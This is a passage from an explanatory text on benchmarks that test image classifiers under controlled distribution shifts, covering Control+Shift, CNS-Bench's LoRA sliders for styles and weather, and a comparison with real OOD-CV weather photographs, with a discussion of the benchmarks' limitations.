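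The hemispheres are a simplification. To make an overlap shift, Friedman and Chowers place each code halfway between a random point on the sphere and a fixed target point, then move the target. Their codes for CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 numbers, and in that many dimensions a random point is almost always nearly perpendicular to the target. The codes therefore gather in a thin band about 45 degrees from the target instead of filling the hemisphere. Rotating a thin band reduces the overlap with its original position much faster than rotating a hemisphere does. A larger angle still means a more intense shift, but the true intensity at 45 degrees could be far above 0.25.

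The generated images resembled CIFAR-10 or ImageNet pictures, and the shifted ones did not look drastically different from the training ones. Every classifier still lost accuracy on the shifted images, most of all under the truncation shift. At the widest truncation setting, the ImageNet-style pictures had such strong artifacts that Friedman and Chowers usually left them out. Poorer image quality could also explain some of the loss under milder truncation shifts.

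To compare the three shifts on one scale, they measured how far the test images are from the training images. For each of the $M$ test images $x$, they find the nearest training image $y$ and average the distances:

$$D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{x \in \text{test}} \; \min_{y \in \text{train}} d(x, y)$$

On the CIFAR-10 versions, accuracy fell almost linearly with $D$. Training with randomly altered images made the slope gentler, but those models still lost about 10%. Because the line relates accuracy to distance between images, it does not show that every ten degrees of rotation, or every tenth of intensity, lowers accuracy by the same amount. Friedman and Chowers add that a robust classifier shouldn't behave this way, since two pictures can have very different pixels and show the same object.

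Doubling the number of training images from the same region did not make the classifier more robust. Training on images from the whole latent space removed the performance loss, but the test images were then no longer shifted relative to that model's training data.

Control+Shift suits general questions about classifiers, such as whether more data of the same kind improves robustness. It is hard to apply to a particular user's problem because the shifts have no named real-world cause. A turn of 45 degrees might change the pose, colours and background together, and a hospital cannot measure in degrees how much its slides have changed since last year.

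### Sliders for snow and paint: CNS-Bench

*CNS-Bench* has 14 named shifts. Eight are styles (cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo) and six are outdoor conditions (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm). The images come from Stable Diffusion, a public generator that starts with random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture matching a text description.

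Adding "in heavy snow" to the text is the obvious way to get snow, but it offers no control over the amount, and it often changes the whole picture. The CNS-Bench team instead trained small add-ons called LoRA adapters (low-rank adaptation). An adapter is a compact set of changes to the generator's weights. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights, the modified generator has the weights

$$\theta^* = \theta + s \cdot \theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

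The number $s$ scales the adapter's change to the generator's weights. At 0 the generator is unchanged, and at 2 the change is twice as large as at 1. During training, the adapter learns the difference between, for example, "ostrich" and "ostrich in heavy snow". The team trained a separate adapter for each shift and each of 100 ImageNet classes, or 1,400 in all. They switch the adapter on only for the last 75% of the noise-removal steps. By then the layout of the picture has begun to settle, so the ostrich tends to stay in place as $s$ increases and the snow builds up.

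Generated images differ from ImageNet's photographs even without snow. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet recognised 68% of the ordinary Stable Diffusion images. Tuning the generator's internal representation of each class name on ImageNet photographs raised accuracy to 74%.

A stronger setting can also destroy the object. If a slider turns a ladybird into a red blob, a classifier that doesn't label it "ladybird" has made no mistake. The team therefore filters the images with four checks. Two use CLIP to measure how well a picture matches its class name, with and without the shift. The other two compare the picture with its unshifted version, using features from CLIP and from DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels. The team removes any picture that fails two of the four checks.

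On images that people had labelled, this filter removed 88% of those that no longer showed their class and 12% of the good ones. An earlier kind of filter, based only on how well the image matched the text, removed 90% of the bad images and 36% of the good ones. Removing good but difficult images is a serious fault in a robustness test, because the remaining images are easier and make all models look more robust.

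The team generated 420,000 images and kept 192,168, with 32,028 at each of six settings from 0 to 2.5. It kept a picture only if all six versions passed, so the settings have equal numbers of images and each accuracy curve follows the same pictures throughout, as with the noisy digits. The drawback is that the pictures the slider damaged most are missing from the mild settings as well as the strong ones.

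Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues used generated images to build *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for spurious correlations. Its training images pair dog breeds with particular backgrounds, and its test images change those pairings. The benchmark comes in easy, medium and hard versions.

### Failure points and changes in ranking

With a slider, an evaluator can ask at what setting a model first gets a given picture wrong. For a classifier $f$ and a picture $X(s)$ of class $c$, the failure point is

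$$s_{\text{fail}} = \min\{s : f(X(s)) \neq c\}$$

If a model recognises an ostrich at settings 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 but not at 2, its failure point is 2, and the real threshold lies somewhere between 1.5 and 2. Counting the failure points at each setting shows whether a model fails gradually or all at once. Failures increased gradually under snow, while most failures under the cartoon style came at about 1.5. The CNS-Bench team suggests that the models may have switched to ImageNet's "comic book" class. A cartoon of a dog arguably belongs in that class, so some of these failures are a problem with the labels.

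The team tested more than 40 classifiers. The next table gives the accuracy of four networks of different designs, averaged over all 14 shifts.

| Slider setting | ConvNeXt | DeiT3 | ResNet-152 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | 91 | 89 | 87 |
| 1 | 92 | 90 | 88 | 86 |
| 1.5 | 89 | 88 | 85 | 82 |
| 2 | 85 | 84 | 80 | 77 |
| 2.5 | 79 | 79 | 73 | 69 |

Averaged across shifts, the networks ranked in nearly the same order at every setting, but the order changed more under some individual shifts. With the painting style, ViT lost less accuracy than the other networks at a low setting and more at high ones. ConvNeXt's failures rose sharply at 1.5, while DeiT3's increased gradually. With the cartoon style, the ranking stayed the same at every setting.

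These rankings are by accuracy lost, and ViT starts with the lowest accuracy of the four, so it can lose the least at a mild setting without being the most accurate network there. The team also counted two networks as different whenever their ranges of one standard error didn't overlap. This rule is lenient, so with many networks, shifts and settings, some apparent changes in ranking will be due to chance. The painting result is still better evidence than the reversal between CAD and Mixup on noisy digits, because it involves realistic pictures and networks that people use.

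How a network was pretrained also affected its relative corruption error. Among vision transformers of the same size, the error was as low as 0.636 with self-supervised pretraining on ImageNet, 0.722 with supervised pretraining on a much larger version of ImageNet, and 0.926 with supervised training on ordinary ImageNet.

The slope of the line between ordinary and shifted accuracy can also change with the setting. For graffiti, the line became steeper at higher settings, so the same difference in ordinary accuracy between two models corresponded to a larger difference in shifted accuracy. A line fitted at a mild setting would therefore underestimate the accuracy gaps between models at a strong one.

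### Generated weather and real weather: OOD-CV

CNS-Bench compared its generated pictures with OOD-CV, a set of real photographs of ten kinds of object with labelled changes in pose, shape, context, texture or weather. It trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's 8,627 training photographs, then tested it on OOD-CV's bad-weather photographs and on generated pictures of the same kinds of object, with settings up to 3.

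On the generated pictures, accuracy stayed at about 95% up to a setting of 1.5 and began to fall at 2, with fog doing the most harm. It never fell as low as on the real photographs:

| Real weather | Photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3 |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2 |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5 |
| Unclear | 129 | 66.7 |

The team attributes this to a mix of factors in the photographs. Some of the snowy ones are also small, noisy or of poor quality, or show only part of the object, and each of these problems could lower accuracy. The team shows examples of these photographs. If they are right, a slider measures the effect of snow better, but the photographs are more useful for estimating accuracy in a real snowstorm, where the other problems also occur.

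Other explanations fit the numbers equally well. The generated weather may be too mild, even at the highest setting. The filter may have removed the pictures most like a real blizzard, in which snow covers most of the object. Generated objects may also be easier to recognise than photographed ones, since a generator tends to put the object in plain view. Photographing the same objects from the same spot in clear and snowy weather could separate these explanations, because it would keep the size and quality of the image constant.

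The fog figure comes from 24 photographs and has a standard error of about 10 points, so it is not evidence that real fog is worse than real snow. OOD-CV labels these photographs only as "weather", so the team used CLIP to sort them into snow, rain and fog, then checked the results by eye.

Some evidence suggests that the generated styles resemble real ones. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of generated pictures and ImageNet photographs raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of real drawings, sculptures and other renditions, from 27.3% to 37.6%. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell by 2 points.

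### Filter errors, generator bias and uneven steps

People checked a random 300 of the images left after filtering and found that three, or 1%, no longer showed the right object. But a sample of 300 contains only about 50 images from each slider setting. If all three errors were at 2.5, the strongest setting, the error rate there would be about 6%. Some of the best models lost only 5 to 7 points of accuracy at that setting, so an error rate that high could account for much of their apparent loss. Checking more images at 2.5 would settle this with little effort.

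The filter may also favour CLIP and DINOv2 models, because it relies on both and tends to keep pictures that CLIP can still recognise. Models from these two families had the lowest relative corruption errors in the benchmark, but that may be because they are the most robust, having learned from far more images than the others. For ResNet-50, the accuracy curve on the filtered images lies close to the curve on images people selected. The same comparison for CLIP and DINOv2 would show whether the filter gives them an advantage.

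A generator also adds whatever tended to appear with snow in its training images. If most of its snowy pictures had dark conifers and flat light, turning up the snow could add trees and reduce contrast, and a drop in accuracy could come from any of the three changes. CNS-Bench acknowledges that such biases remain and that failures can't always be attributed to the named shift. The rendered elephant avoids this problem because the software changes only what the evaluator asked for. But rendering requires someone to build each object, which CNS-Bench doesn't need for its 100 classes, and snow is very hard to render convincingly.

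Equal steps of the slider do not produce equal changes in the picture. The team asked people whether they could clearly identify the shift:

| Slider setting | Shift clearly visible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 1.5 | 49% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 2.5 | 84% |

The steps from 1 to 1.5 and from 1.5 to 2 each made the shift clear in about another quarter of the pictures, but the last step added only 8 percentage points. A bend in an accuracy curve at 2 could therefore come from the slider as much as from the model. Each class also has its own adapter, so a setting of 2 may produce deep snow in pictures of ostriches and a light dusting in pictures of mailboxes.

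Treating the settings as ranks, as Li and colleagues do with their degrees, avoids assuming equal steps but still requires the shift to grow at every step. By CLIP's measure, it grew in 73% of the steps. CLIP measures snow imperfectly, so the shift may have grown in some of the other steps too. Averages over thousands of pictures will still be in the right order. A failure point for one picture is less trustworthy, because the picture at the next setting up might contain less snow.

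These checks are harder for tissue slides, because it takes a pathologist to confirm that a restained patch still contains tumour, whereas almost anyone can confirm that a generated picture still shows an ostrich. The automatic CLIP filter would be a poor substitute, because CLIP was among the weakest of the eight models Koyun tested on Camelyon17. For staining, an evaluator could change the colours of real patches with a simple formula instead of using a generator, which leaves the cells in place and keeps the original label. The formula would not reproduce differences in scanners or patients, so the resulting curve would apply only to staining.
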